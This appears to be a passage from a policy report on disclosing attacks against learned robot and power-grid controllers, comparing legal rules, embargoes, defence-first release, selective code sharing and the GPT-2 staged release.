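The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers, not researchers. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network and is sold in the EU, which would include many robots and industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public.

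A laboratory demonstration does not trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, because exploitation under the Act means use by a malicious actor without the owner's permission. If a thief used a published attack against a customer's robot, the 24 hours would start as soon as the maker learned of it. The Act does not cover cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules, or a reinforcement learning policy that a plant builds only for its own use. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports.

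Legal protection for researchers is patchier. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, but this policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. Belgium has protected such researchers by law since 2023, provided they do no more than necessary, promptly report what they find, and do not publish without the consent of the national cybersecurity centre. Portugal created a similar exemption in December 2025. Such protection matters most to teams that probe a working plant without permission, since those that attack their own robot seldom need it.

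China restricts publication most directly. Rules in force since September 2021 generally forbid researchers from publishing a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, and require them to include a remedy or precaution when they do publish. The rules also prohibit releasing tools made to exploit flaws and sending unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

Courts can also block publication. In 2013 Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the High Court in London against researchers at Birmingham and Nijmegen who had broken the cryptography in a chip used to prevent car theft. The researchers had told the chip's maker months earlier. They could not present their full paper at USENIX Security that year, and published it in 2015 with one sentence removed. The injunction delayed the analysis, but software containing the chip's secret algorithm had been on the internet since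 2009.

Export controls seem less likely to apply. US and EU rules cover certain tools for producing or controlling software that breaks into computers, and a program that misleads a control policy may not fit that definition. Both sets of rules also largely exempt published information. A US researcher may therefore need a licence to send controlled code privately to a foreign colleague but not to post it openly, which discourages the more careful way of sharing it.

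Funders can also attach conditions. US defence contracts may require approval before publication, though fundamental research is normally exempt. Rathbun and colleagues received money from DARPA, the US National Science Foundation, Amazon and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving for their work on tampered simulators, and still released their code.

### Delaying until those affected know

Researchers can delay publication, withholding everything for a time. In 2017 researchers privately told Intel and other companies about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors that could let one program read another's data. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and began to work out the reason, so the news came out on 3 January. Some smaller cloud companies and software projects had no advance notice and had to start their repairs that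 week.

The delay gave the largest companies about seven months to prepare, but it also kept independent researchers from checking the proposed fixes. It ended early because the repairs gave clues to what was being fixed, which is hard to avoid when many organisations must change public software. A private update to one supplier's controllers would attract less attention.

USENIX's rules let authors request a delay in publication. A paper accepted in the first round for 2027 would normally appear after 14 January, but its authors can ask USENIX to hold it until 11 August, about 30 weeks later. By the earlier estimate, retraining and retesting a plant controller might take 12 to 34 weeks, so the delay would often be long enough, though not for a site that must wait a year to install a sensor.

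### Publishing a defence with the attack

Shi and colleagues did this with ANYmal, publishing the attack and the successful retraining in one paper. This withholds nothing and helps replication, because other teams can test both the attack and the repair. But the extra research may delay a warning that operators could already use.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest a variation in which researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and release those more freely than the attack. Tenable's checks for insecure industrial devices worked much like this.

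A published defence can give false comfort if nobody installs it or if it works only on the machine in the paper. ANYmal's new policy does not protect another maker's robot, which would have to be retrained and tested separately.

### Reporting results without the code, or sharing it selectively

In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could interfere with a Jeep's brakes and transmission over the internet. They had been in contact with the manufacturer for months. They planned to publish much of their work but not the part that rewrote the software on one chip, which had taken them months to develop. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The recall shows that a manufacturer can act on a convincing demonstration even if the complete attack program is not published.

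Leaving out code also makes it harder for honest readers to check a claimed success rate or test a new defence against the same attack. Withholding it offers less protection as AI agents get better at rebuilding the missing code.

Sharing code with vetted researchers avoids some of that loss. Grover was a 2019 model built to write fake news so that others could study it. Its developers at first gave the larger version's trained weights only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. For sensitive material, USENIX recommends public repositories that can restrict access, so that the files remain permanently available to people the authors approve.

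Selective sharing requires someone to judge the requests, and well-known universities will probably get approval more easily than a small utility's contractor. One leak also ends the arrangement. Meta offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly within about a week. Selective sharing works better for code that only a few defenders need than for a model that thousands of people want.

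### Testing only on artificial systems

Researchers can also withhold details that would identify a real target. Pan and colleagues attacked controllers on standard test grids, so an attacker would not learn from their paper which lines matter most in any particular country. Other teams can still repeat a test-grid experiment exactly, which they could not do with a secret model of a real network. One security paper reviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues left out the brands of the vulnerable devices for a similar reason.

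The drawback is that operators learn less about their own risk. A controller that fails on a simplified grid may be safe behind real protective equipment, or may have weaknesses that the simplified grid cannot show. This kind of restraint also fails when the method carries over to real machines, as the attack on ANYmal did.

### GPT-2 as a precedent

OpenAI combined several of these measures in 2019. In February it described the language model GPT-2 and released the smallest of four versions, but held back the trained weights of the larger ones for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. OpenAI called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", as quoted by Shevlane and Dafoe. It released the next two versions in May and August and the largest in November. In the meantime, it let selected research partners study the withheld models.

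Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their own version of the largest model in August, about three months before OpenAI did. They built on code that Grover's team had published, and put the cost at roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which they thought made partial release futile. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for taking much longer.

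The students showed that withholding the weights delayed capable outsiders by about six months. This does not show that withholding them was futile, since a wrongdoer without the students' training or computing budget would still have had to wait. They also showed that the effect of one group's caution depends on what others publish. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the delay had helped or that the danger had been small from the start.

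How well the comparison with GPT-2 applies to attacks on learned controllers depends on what researchers withhold. GPT-2 learned from public web pages, so outsiders could gather similar material. Other specialists can likewise rebuild a general attack method from a description. Withholding an attack fitted to one chemical plant should work for longer, because outsiders lack the plant's data.

### Two attacks on learned controllers

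Rathbun and colleagues published their general method for attacking robots in full. A long delay would have achieved little, because no single supplier could have fixed the weakness. But giving the maintainers of widely used simulators a few months' notice might have helped them tighten their checks on new releases.

Whether to publish the code is a harder decision. People who build detectors need tampered simulators to test them on, but most robot developers do not. A restricted repository would have given detector builders access while withholding a ready-made attack tool from everyone else, though it would have slowed replication and required some work to vet requests. Because no existing defence directly applied, a program that searches simulators for suspicious behaviour would have been the most useful thing to publish alongside the paper.

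Suppose a team repeated Pan and colleagues' experiment on an accurate model of a national grid and found a few lines whose loss defeats the learned controller. The list of lines would be useful to a saboteur whether or not the grid used RL, and other scientists would not need it. The team should give the list and the attack program to the operator, which could return to conventional control while it retrained the policy. The team could then run the same method on a standard test grid and publish that version with its code. Other researchers could check the method, and other operators could apply it to their own grids, without anyone learning the national grid's weak points.
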